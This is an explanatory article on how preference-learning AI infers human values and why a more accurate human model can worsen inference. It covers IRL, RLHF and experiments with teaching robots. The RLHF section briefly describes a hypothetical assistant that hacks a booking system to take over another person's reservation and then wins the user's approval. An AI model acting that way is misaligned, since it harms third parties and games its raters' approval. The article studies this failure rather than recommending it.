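# When better models of human behaviour make preference-learning AI worse

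## How a machine infers what people want from what they do

A preference learner is an AI system that works out what people want from what they do, say or choose, and then acts on the result. Examples include a video app that builds a feed from viewing history, a robot that infers the purpose of a demonstration by watching it, and a chat assistant trained on people's ratings of its answers. Engineers use such systems because writing goals by hand works badly. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan (2024) recalls worrying about a robot that is told to clean a room and finds a carefully built house of cards in it. The robot's instructions don't say to leave the cards alone, but the fact that somebody built the house is a fair clue that they care about it.

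To infer what people want from what they do, a system has to assume something about how behaviour relates to wants, and that assumption can be wrong. Modelling people more accurately sometimes makes the system worse, even though it is the obvious remedy.

### The parts of a preference learner

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party at which a guest has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may keep reaching for them while hoping that somebody will move the bowl.

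This host has all the parts of a preference learner. The observed behaviour is the guest's eating. The human model is the host's estimate of how likely a guest is to take another chip, given what the guest values and where the bowl stands. A reward function describes what the guest values by giving a score to each state, action or outcome. Before the first chip, the host has a prior, which is a probability for each reward function the guest might have. The host updates those probabilities after each chip, ends with an inferred reward, and picks an action that scores well by it. The inference depends on a link assumption, which is whatever the learner takes for granted about how behaviour relates to values. This host assumes that people eat what they want to eat.

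Researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when the learner's job is to recover a reward function from observed actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three human models behind most IRL algorithms. In one, the person always acts optimally. In another, the person trades reward against keeping their behaviour random (the technical name is maximal causal entropy). The remaining one is the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model:

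P(action) ∝ exp(value / temperature)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each option by the total across all options gives probabilities that add up to one. People in this model make random errors, but they choose better options exponentially more often. When the temperature is near zero, they nearly always take the best option, and when it is very high, they choose almost at random. In a task with many steps, the value of an action includes the later rewards it makes possible.

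Suppose the guest has one of two reward functions. A chip-lover gets +1 from another chip and 0 from leaving it. A guest who would rather stop gets −1 and 0. With the temperature at 1, the chip-lover takes the next chip with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73. For the guest who would rather stop the figure is 0.37 / 1.37 = 0.27. The host starts at even odds and sees one chip go. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what happened, and rescales:

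P(chip-lover, given one chip eaten) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

A second chip raises the probability that the guest loves chips to 0.88, and a third raises it to 0.95. These figures also depend on the prior. A host who started at 0.20 would reach 0.40 after the first chip. Suppose a refill has a value of +1 if the guest loves chips and −1 if the guest wants to stop. After one chip, its expected value is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Leaving the bowl alone has a value of 0, so the host refills it.

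### Predicting, inferring and deciding

There are three ways to grade the host. Predictive accuracy is how well the host forecasts what guests do. Inferential accuracy is how well the host recovers the values behind that behaviour. Decision quality is how good the host's actions are by the guest's real values. Only predictive accuracy is easy to measure from a log of behaviour. The other two depend on the guest's values, and nobody observes human values directly, as Steinhardt and Evans stress in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

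The three grades can differ in the same party example. Suppose the guest really wants to stop but still takes a chip on nine of ten occasions. Two hosts watch all ten. They share the even prior, the two candidate reward functions and the noisy-rational link, and differ only in temperature. One thinks people are erratic. The other has watched many guests and knows that they are consistent.

| Host | Temperature | Forecast that the guest takes the next chip | Probability left for "wants to stop" |
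|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks people erratic | 5 | 53% | 17% |
| Knows people are consistent | 0.5 | 88% | about 1 in 9 million |

The guest's actual rate is 90%, so the second host forecasts far better, but is almost certain of something false. Suppose both hosts can also ask the guest outright, with a penalty of 0.1 for the awkwardness. With these numbers, asking is better than refilling whenever the host is less than 90% sure. The first host therefore asks, learns the truth and moves the bowl, while the second refills it without asking.

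The figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A sharper model makes each chip stronger evidence, but if the link is wrong, nearly all of that evidence supports the wrong conclusion.

The forecasts in the table start from past behaviour, which is all that a deployed system has. An experimenter who knows what each subject wants can set a harder test by scoring how well the model forecasts behaviour given the subject's true values. The second host does badly on this test, since a temperature of 0.5 implies that a guest who wants to stop eats only 12% of the time, compared with 45% at a temperature of 5. The harder test would therefore have caught this mistake, but it doesn't catch all of them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, score prediction in the harder way and still find that a better forecaster can be worse at inferring what people want.

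A wrong inference can also lead to the right decision. A host who believes that a guest loves chips, when the guest only likes them, has inferred the wrong reward function but still correctly refills the bowl.

### The link assumption in robots, feeds and chat assistants

In IRL, the link between preferences and behaviour is in the likelihood, the probability that the human model gives to each behaviour under each reward function. Besides a view about rationality, the likelihood usually includes assumptions about what the person knows and how competent they are. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes the person knew the opening hours, it will infer that they wanted something other than coffee, such as a walk. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that IRL also treats the observed agent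 as approximately optimal. Under that assumption, a learner would infer that a beginner who produces a clumsy result wanted that result. The paper argues that this problem is becoming more pressing for personalised AI assistants, which will have to infer what people want in tasks they have not yet mastered.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that a platform shows, link behaviour to preferences more crudely, by assuming that engagement means satisfaction. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, replies, viewing time or session length. Kleinberg and colleagues note that platforms rank content by signals such as "likes, comments and playtime". Their paper supposes a platform that sincerely wants happy users, so any failure comes from how it interprets behaviour rather than from greed. The assumption has some basis. A host who takes an empty salad bowl as a sign that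 guests want more is usually right. But a team can get better at predicting viewing time without ever testing whether it tracks what viewers want.

For chat assistants the link is that the rater's choice marks the better answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer, and that reward model becomes the training target for the language model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) sets out the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂,

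P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the noisy-rational model again, with two options and a temperature of 1. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does without a separate reward model, keeps the same formula. Real preferences deviate from it, and a rater may also approve of something they would reject if they knew more. In Dragan's example a user asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that has none left. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name over somebody else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

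A learned reward like this may predict ratings well and still be bad to maximise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes it as a mixture, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a feature that raters happen to reward, and α is the weight on q. If α = 0.5, a plain answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.1 scores 0.45, while a padded one with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 scores 0.75, so training favours the padded one. The harder the training pushes towards high reward, the more s can dominate. In a small example in an appendix to the paper, the reward seems to forecast acceptability well on the training data, yet a smaller share of the answers is truly acceptable after RLHF.

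### The thesis, and why it is surprising

The thesis is this: with the link assumption fixed, a gain in predictive accuracy can lower inferential accuracy or decision quality.

"Fixed" means that the learner keeps interpreting behaviour in the same way, as pursuit of value or as a sign of satisfaction, while everything else about the model can improve, including the temperature, the amount of data and the size of the network. The distinction is slightly less clear in IRL, because the link is part of the human model. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the link, but allowing for people who put off things they care about does. The word "can" limits the claim to what is possible. Evidence is needed to show how often it happens and in which systems.

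It is surprising that a better human model can lead to worse results, because an exact model combined with a correct prior leads to the best average results possible from the same observations. If the prior matches how common each set of values is, and the model gives the exact probability of each behaviour under each set, then among all the people who behave in a given way, the learner's updated probabilities equal the true proportions who hold each set of values. The learner gets the best average results by choosing the best action for that mixture, whichever behaviour it observes. Individuals can still lose out. If the host's model at temperature 1 were exact, about one in twenty of the guests who took three chips in a row would want to stop but would get a refill.

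A step towards the exact model is not guaranteed to bring any of the benefit. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, study agents who learn from signals while holding a wrong idea of how those signals arise. In their baseline setting, no biased learner beats the correct one, as the benchmark requires, but a less biased learner can do worse than a more biased one. Suppose two people get good and bad news about their own ability. The first reacts to both kinds with a tenth of the proper strength. The second reacts correctly to bad news and slightly too strongly to good news. After one piece of news, the second is closer to the truth. Given enough news, the first does better in every decision problem, because underreacting to good news and underreacting to bad news cancel out, while a lopsided error keeps accumulating. The version published in the *American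 Economic Review* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2024) retains the finding that some "large" biases outperform "vanishingly small" ones.

These results are about economic agents and don't directly cover any AI system, but they rule out a general theorem that a less wrong model always does less harm. That matters because, as Skalse and Abate argue, no human model will ever be completely free of misspecification outside very narrow domains. A model is misspecified when the process it assumes differs from the one that actually produces the behaviour. In practice, then, improving a human model means replacing one wrong model with another. In a plain-language companion article, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they ask whether sound inference needs a highly accurate model or only a roughly accurate one, and the answer depends on the kind of error.

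### Two simpler problems that look similar

More data corrects the chance errors a learner makes when it has seen too little, but it does not correct a wrong link between what people want and what they do. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, the economists Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) remove sampling error by supposing that the researcher sees the full distribution of the data. Estimates from a misspecified model still settle on a "pseudo-true" value, the one that fits best, which often differs from the quantity the researcher wanted to know. The data can put a lower bound on how wrong the model is, but not an upper bound. In the party example, the host who thinks people are erratic was sensibly cautious after ten occasions, but only because the data were few. If that host watches a hundred occasions and the guest still eats nine times in ten, the host's remaining doubt also falls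 to about one in nine million.

The two problems can make each other worse. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, when developers draw pairs of answers at random, any departure from the Bradley-Terry model raises the number of comparisons they need for n items from order n log n to order n². For 500 items, the threshold is a departure of about 0.000016 in the choice probabilities, and human raters are never that consistent.

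The other problem is ambiguity. Several reward functions may fit the same behaviour equally well, even when the human model is exactly right. In the noisy-rational model, adding 10 to the value of every option changes no probability, because the extra factor cancels. Doubling every value along with the temperature also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Skalse and Abate distinguish ambiguity from misspecification as follows. Let g be the process that turns values into behaviour, f the learner's model of it, and R* the true reward function. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). If f and g are the same, R produces the same behaviour as R*, and the learner can allow for this by staying unsure among all the rewards that do. If f and g differ, R still fits the behaviour perfectly but may be a reward that the correct model would have ruled out.

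Researchers have proved that, without a correct map from rewards to behaviour, behaviour alone does not determine what a person values. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) get around this by collecting behaviour from tasks whose rewards they already know, then training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the human. Given enough data, this is as good as exact Bayesian inference, provided that people behave in deployment as they did in the training set. The method also requires someone to know the rewards for the training tasks, and a platform's click logs do not contain them.

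## People teaching a robot: the model that predicted better did not infer better

People act differently when they know somebody is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook working alone prepares it safely in the quickest way, but a cook with a pupil may wash their hands with obvious care after touching the raw meat, to show that it must not touch other food. A robot that learns from demonstrations therefore has to assume either that the person is just doing the task or that they are trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan studied what happens when the robot's assumption is wrong, and whether a model that predicts people better fixes the problem.

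### Literal and pedagogic humans and robots

Milli and Dragan call a person who simply does the task a literal human, and they model this person as noisy-rational. A literal robot assumes it is watching such a person and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A pedagogic human chooses demonstrations that will lead a literal robot to the right reward function. A pedagogic robot assumes it is watching a pedagogic human.

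In the paper's illustration, a robot knows that pavement is allowed and has to learn from one walk whether grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes each surface half the time, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. If the robot starts at even odds and sees somebody walk on the pavement, its conclusion depends on which kind of human it assumes. The literal robot, which assumes a literal human, calculates the probability that grass is allowed as (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3. The pedagogic robot, which assumes a pedagogic human, puts it at 0, because that human would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

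The literal robot has drawn too weak a conclusion if the person was teaching, and the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false if the person was just walking. To compare the two mistakes, this example uses an invented payoff of 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the robot ends up giving to the true rule. Averaged over the two possible rules about grass, the four pairings score as follows.

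| | Pedagogic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Literal human | 0.75 | 0.83 |

### Why the literal robot is safer

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings fall in this order whatever the task, although some of them may tie. They treat learning as a common-payoff game, which means that the human and the robot receive the same payoff, U(H, R). The payoff can be the accuracy of the robot's inference or the reward that its actions bring. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. Then

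U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality.

1. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic human. Hence U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. H₁ is by definition an improvement on H₀ for somebody facing the literal robot. Hence U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. R₀ is by definition the best response to H₀, so no other robot does better with a literal human. Hence U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

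The proof requires only the robot to respond perfectly; the person can be irrational in any way, as long as trying to teach the literal robot does not lower the payoff. The proof also covers deeper levels of mutual reasoning, such as a person who tailors their teaching to a pedagogic robot. At every level, a robot that overestimates people's reasoning by one step does no better than a robot that underestimates it by one step.

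The ranking doesn't settle which robot to build, because the pedagogic robot is still at least as good with people who are actually teaching. The literal robot has a better worst case, since U(H₀, R₀) is at least as high as U(H₀, R₁). Which robot does better on average depends on what share of people teach. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot gains 1/18 with each person who is teaching and loses 1/12 with each person who isn't, so it does better only if more than 60% of people are teaching.

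### The experiment with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from the 2016 study. Ho and colleagues had recruited sixty people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and dropped two because of missing data. Participants moved around a gridworld, a board of coloured tiles, towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours (orange, purple and cyan) was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gave 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point.

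After some training rounds, the experimenters told everybody which colours were safe. People in the literal condition played only for points. People in the pedagogic condition were also told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different board. They would receive the other person's points as an extra bonus.

The teachers visited a greater variety of safe colours than the others did, and they returned more often to tiles they had already crossed, an average of 1.38 times against 0.10. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task, generally learned the reward functions better from the teachers. This result is an example of the theorem's middle inequality in real data.

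For their own robots, Milli and Dragan borrowed the human models of Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The pedagogic model changes the reward that the person pursues at each step:

r′ = r + κ × (rise in the literal robot's probability for the true reward function)

r is the ordinary reward, and κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. The modelled person is noisily rational, so they are more likely to choose options with a higher r′. Both robots started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, and each guessed the one to which it gave the highest probability at the end. Milli and Dragan scored each robot by how often its guess was right.

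The pedagogic robot paired with people who were not teaching had the lowest accuracy of the four pairings. It did significantly worse than the literal robot did with teachers, as the theorem implies. With people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot should have done better according to the theorem, but the literal robot was slightly more accurate, though not significantly so. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the pedagogic robot is worse with teachers, only that its predicted advantage did not appear.

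This is odd, because the pedagogic model predicted those same people better. When Milli and Dragan compared the two models person by person, the pedagogic model was the better fit for 70.0% of the teachers, and the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the non-teachers. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, later fitted both kinds of model to each participant and found the same pattern. Adding a teaching motive significantly improved the fit for teachers (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for the others (p = 0.15).

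Replacing the literal model with the pedagogic model also changes the link assumption, and the change is in the right direction when people are teaching. Even so, the robot's inferences did not measurably improve.

### A much better fit with no better inference

When Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal robot. The problem therefore came from some mismatch between the model and real teachers. The 70.0% figure suggested that some people in the teaching condition weren't really teaching. In a simulation where people followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

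Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person switches between the two styles from move to move:

P(action) = α × P(action under the pedagogic model) + (1 − α) × P(action under the literal model)

For the teachers as a group, the best α was 0.5, but even α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because a few unexpected moves can greatly reduce a model's likelihood. Suppose the pedagogic model gives a move a probability of one in a million, while the literal model gives it 0.3. Mixing in 1% of the literal model makes that move about 3,000 times as likely, and lowers the probability of every other move by at most 1%.

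They then gave the pedagogic robot this mixture as its human model and ran it on the real teachers' demonstrations, but it did no better than before. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was made no difference either. The lack of improvement is less puzzling if most of the gain in fit came from handling a few strange moves, since a strange move may reveal little about which tiles are safe.

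Switching between teaching and doing can't fully explain the result, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge. In simulation it lowered the pedagogic robot's performance by about ten percentage points, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot. Real teachers must differ from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. The model's settings may be partly responsible, because Ho and colleagues chose them in 2018 to make the simulated routes look like human ones and did not tune them for inference.

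### Predictive and inferential likelihood

Milli and Dragan's explanation starts from two ways of scoring a human model. Take n demonstrations for which the experimenter knows both the person's reward function θᵢ and their behaviour xᵢ. A human model m gives a probability m(x | θ) to each behaviour under each reward function. Its predictive likelihood is the probability that it gives to everything people did:

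L_X(m) = ∏ᵢ m(xᵢ | θᵢ)

Its inferential likelihood is the probability that a robot using the model, with prior p(θ), gives to the true reward functions after seeing the behaviour:

L_Θ(m) = ∏ᵢ [ m(xᵢ | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / Σ_θ m(xᵢ | θ) p(θ) ]

The symbol ∏ᵢ means the product over all n demonstrations, and Σ_θ means the sum over all candidate reward functions.

Their Claim 5.1 is that one model can have a higher predictive likelihood than another but a lower inferential likelihood. The proof is an example with two goals, three behaviours and nine data points. The table gives the number of times each behaviour occurs in the data, followed by the probabilities under two models, m₁ and m₂.

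| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, goal A (3 cases) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Data, goal B (6 cases) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| m₁, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| m₁, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| m₂, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| m₂, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The models differ only in what they expect from people with goal B. Multiplying the probabilities of the nine observed behaviours gives

L_X(m₁) = (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033

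L_X(m₂) = (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008

so m₁ predicts the data four times as well.

For inference, the robot starts with a prior of 1/2 for each goal. Under both models x₁ proves that the goal is A and x₃ proves that it is B, so six of the nine cases contribute a factor of 1. Only the three cases of x₂ leave any doubt. Under m₁, x₂ is equally likely for both goals, so the robot gives each goal a probability of 1/2. Under m₂, x₂ is twice as likely for goal B, so the robot gives 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. One of the three cases really has goal A and two have goal B, which gives

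L_Θ(m₁) = (1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125

L_Θ(m₂) = (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

The worse predictor is better at inferring the goals. The preprint misprints one value as (1/3)(2/3)³, which equals 8/81, or about 0.099, and would reverse the claim by putting m₂ below m₁. The exponent should be 2 because there are only two cases of x₂ with goal B, and with that correction the claim holds.

### Errors that cancel

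In this example, m₁'s probabilities match the frequencies in the data exactly: two thirds of the people with goal A do x₁, two thirds of the people with goal B do x₃, and everybody else does x₂. The only mistake is in the prior, because the robot assumes that the goals are equally common, while the data contain three cases of A and six of B.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Among people who do x₂, the true odds of B against A are 2 to 1, but m₁ leaves the even prior unchanged, at 1 to 1. The model m₂ overstates how often people with goal B do x₂ by a factor of 2, which happens to be the factor missing from the prior. The two errors cancel, so m₂ gives the true odds. Its inferential likelihood of 4/27 is the highest that any model could reach on these data.

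Correcting the prior to 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B reverses the result. Now m₁ gives the right odds of 2 to 1, and its inferential likelihood is 4/27 ≈ 0.148. m₂ counts the difference twice and gives odds of 4 to 1, so its inferential likelihood falls to (1/5)(4/5)² = 16/125 = 0.128. This agrees with the principle that nothing does better than an exact model with a correct prior.

However, a wrong prior can't explain the result of the gridworld experiment. Every participant played one round with each of the eight reward functions, so the robots' equal prior over those functions matched the data.

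A better predictor can also infer worse when the prior is right, provided that both models contain errors. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

L_X(m) = L_Θ(m) × ∏ᵢ m(xᵢ) / ∏ᵢ p(θᵢ)

where m(x) is the probability that the model gives to behaviour x overall, averaged over all the goals. The prior probabilities in the denominator are the same for every model. A model can therefore gain predictive likelihood by forecasting better how common each behaviour is, whatever the person's goal. Improvements of this kind don't help a robot to tell one goal from another.

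Suppose orange tiles are safe in half of all rounds. People step on one 80% of the time when orange is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. Also, 90% of people go round the left side of the board, whatever the tiles are worth. The first model has the right figures for the tiles but puts the chance of going left at 50%. The second has the right figure for going left but uses 60% and 40% for the tiles. The second model predicts behaviour better, assigning an average probability of 0.40 to what people actually do, against 0.30 for the first (both averages are geometric means, since likelihoods multiply). But it is worse at inferring from that behaviour whether orange is safe, assigning the truth an average probability of 0.55, against 0.61 for the first.

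Something similar may have happened with the real teachers. A model that accounts for loops and detours will predict a teacher's route better, but it improves the robot's inference only if it also captures which loops go with which reward function. Milli and Dragan suggest this gap between prediction and inference as a possible explanation of their result, but their experiment doesn't distinguish it from other explanations.

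### Fitting the model for inference

If the goal is inference, it makes sense to fit the human model for it. Milli and Dragan propose choosing the model with the highest inferential likelihood, but warn that this is much harder to compute because it involves a sum over θ, the possible reward functions. An engineer can score a prediction using only the probability of the behaviour under the person's true reward function, but scoring an inference also requires its probability under every other reward function the person might have had. This is easy with eight candidates, but twenty kinds of tile, each safe or dangerous, give more than a million, and the engineer has to work out the modelled person's route for each.

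Statisticians have long faced the same choice when they train classifiers. According to *Inference with Discriminative Posterior* (2008), fitting for prediction gives better inferences if the true process is among the models under consideration; otherwise, fitting directly for inference is better. Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, so this favours Milli and Dragan's proposal. But the amount of data also matters. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) summarises Ng and Jordan's comparison of two simple classifiers, in which the directly fitted one usually did better once the sample was large enough but could do worse when data were very scarce. Demonstrations from people whose goals are known are usually scarce; the gridworld experiment, for example, produced 464.

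Another drawback is that, with an even prior, fitting for inferential likelihood on the nine data points would select m₂, which builds the prior's error into the human model. If the robot then met people among whom the two goals were equally common, it would give goal B a probability of 2/3 after seeing x₂, when the correct probability is 1/2. Correcting the prior is better in this example, and only requires counting how many people in the data have each goal.

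Schwarzer and colleagues' method extends the proposal by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The network predicts a numerical reward for individual states and learns from the size of its errors, so it does not need to sum over candidate reward functions. It scored close to the maximum on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, and on simulated robot-arm tasks it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The main difficulty becomes collecting behaviour with known rewards, rather than computation.

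### Cases where a richer human model helped

People themselves seem to benefit a little from knowing that somebody is teaching them. In 2018, Ho and colleagues showed the 464 gridworld demonstrations to new participants, who had to judge which colours were safe. They told some participants that the player was trying to show them the answer. Being told this multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.14, which would raise an observer from 80% correct to 82%. The odds rose more, by a factor of about 1.5, when the player really was teaching.

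Based on Milli and Dragan's theorem, one would expect observers to do worse when they mistake an ordinary player for a teacher. Ho and colleagues found no sign of this, although the instruction may simply have made people pay more attention.

The 2020 paper also ran literal and pedagogic computer observers on the real demonstrations, and Ho and colleagues report the same general pattern as in people. This is hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's result, which used demonstrations from the same experiment. Different scoring may partly explain the conflict. Ho and colleagues measured how much probability the observer gave to the truth about each colour, while Milli and Dragan counted how often the robot's single best guess had all three colours right. A robot can give the truth more probability without its best guess being right more often.

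Other work suggests that it matters which part of the human model improves. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming noisy rationality badly harms inference when the person is short-sighted or irrational in some other systematic way. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of irrationality did much better, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also identifies conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model.

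The pedagogic approach has come closest to succeeding with language. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) paired people in a flight-booking game. One player had hidden preferences. Over several rounds, that player described the flight they wanted and the other had to choose it. Dragan is also an author of this paper, and its human model is another half-and-half mixture, in which people speak partly to get the right flight booked now and partly to describe what they like in general.

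A learner using the mixture picked the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% using only the first motive and 57.8% using only the second. Both differences were statistically significant, so a richer account of why people say what they say did improve inference here. However, Lin and colleagues evaluated the learners on only the 91 highest-scoring of their 813 games, and players who communicate that well are the most likely to fit a model of helpful speakers.

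## The procrastinator and the hundred-day project: fitting actions while misreading goals

Milli and Dragan's participants knew the rules of the game and were playing for points. In ordinary life, people also put things off, give in to temptation and overlook options in predictable ways. A learner that treats these habits as random error, or as preferences, can forecast a person's actions well and still get their goals wrong. Steinhardt and Evans built several small examples that show how this happens.

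### Alice leaves it until the last day

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a reward of −1, or waits, which has a reward of 0. One day's work completes the task and later brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The learner has to infer R, which measures how much she cares about the task. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

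A perfectly rational person would do the work on day 1 if R were large enough to justify it, since waiting only adds to the penalty, and otherwise would never do it. Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to a learner that assumes noisy rationality, with an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, the learner assigned a high probability to R being too small to justify the work, meaning that Alice didn't care much about the task. When she did the work on the last day, its estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started.

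A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the jump comes from. Suppose Alice either cares or doesn't, and is either consistent or erratic, with all four combinations equally likely at first. A consistent Alice acts on her values on all but one day in 10,000. An erratic Alice tosses a coin each day, whatever her values. Bayes' rule then gives these figures:

| Evidence so far | Probability that Alice cares | Forecast that she waits next day |
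|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Six days of waiting | 1.5% | 98% |
| Eight days of waiting | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Eight days of waiting, then work | 49% | 51% (first day of a similar task) |

During the eight days Alice waits, the learner's forecasts of her behaviour improve while its inference about her goals gets worse. A consistent Alice who cared would have worked on day 1, so the learner concludes that she is consistent and doesn't care. When she works on day 9, which had a probability of one in 10,000 under that theory, the learner switches to the theory that she is erratic. Because an erratic person's behaviour reveals nothing about her values, the learner's estimate of whether she cares returns to the prior.

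The learner now treats all nine days as noise. It predicts a roughly 50% chance that Alice will start her next task on the first day, although she will almost certainly wait. The jump may also come too late to help her, since an assistant that relied on the estimate from day 6 might have cancelled her reminders with three days to go.

### Giving the present extra weight

Steinhardt and Evans also tried a learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting. Discounting means giving a later reward less weight than an immediate one. Most IRL algorithms assume exponential discounting, in which a reward d days away has a weight of γᵈ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. In hyperbolic discounting the weight is 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply it falls. The weight drops sharply at first and then flattens out, so a person's choices can reverse over time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent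 Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, this person takes the $100 instead.

The same reversal can explain Alice's behaviour. Suppose that k = 1, that R = 2.4 and arrives the day after she works, and that the penalty for delay is negligible. Working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her, while working tomorrow, seen from today, is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3. So although she cares about the task throughout, she plans to work tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same calculation again. On day 9 she can't postpone the work any longer, so she does it, because 0.2 is better than nothing.

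The second learner allowed for Alice being either noisily rational or a hyperbolic discounter. It never assigned a high probability to the possibility that she didn't care.

If the learner knows how Alice discounts, her delay reveals more about R than good planning would have. With k = 1, she waits until the last day only if R is between 2 and 3, whereas a rational person who works on day 1 shows only that R is above 1. *Human irrationality* reports the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Watching drivers who planned only three steps ahead removed about half of the learner's uncertainty, because their behaviour varied with their reward function. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward function, so the learner found out almost nothing. The learner needs the right model to benefit. With the noisy-rational model,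 it could do worse than if it had kept its prior.

The learner also needs to know whether people foresee their own lapses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and a benefit of 30 follows one step later. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A naive person doesn't foresee this and buys a membership they never use, while a sophisticated person foresees it and never joins. Both value fitness equally, but a learner that assumed rationality would conclude that the sophisticated person had no interest in it.

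Evans and colleagues built both types into a learner that infers preferences, noise and discounting together. They showed it three trips by a diner, two to a doughnut shop and one to a vegetarian café. On the café trip, the diner took a longer route that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The learner inferred a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the detour to noise.

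When fifty people judged the same trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café. That is too close to half to offer much support, and people's guesses about an invented diner are a weak standard anyway. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

### Other reasons for waiting

Alice might also have been waiting for a free afternoon. If a task is more of a burden on some days than others, a perfectly rational person may put it off in the hope of an easier day. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies whether an observer can distinguish this kind of delay from delay caused by overweighting the present. It uses a simpler form of discounting, in which β multiplies every later payoff. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, while a person with β = 0.8 discounts all later payoffs by an extra 20%.

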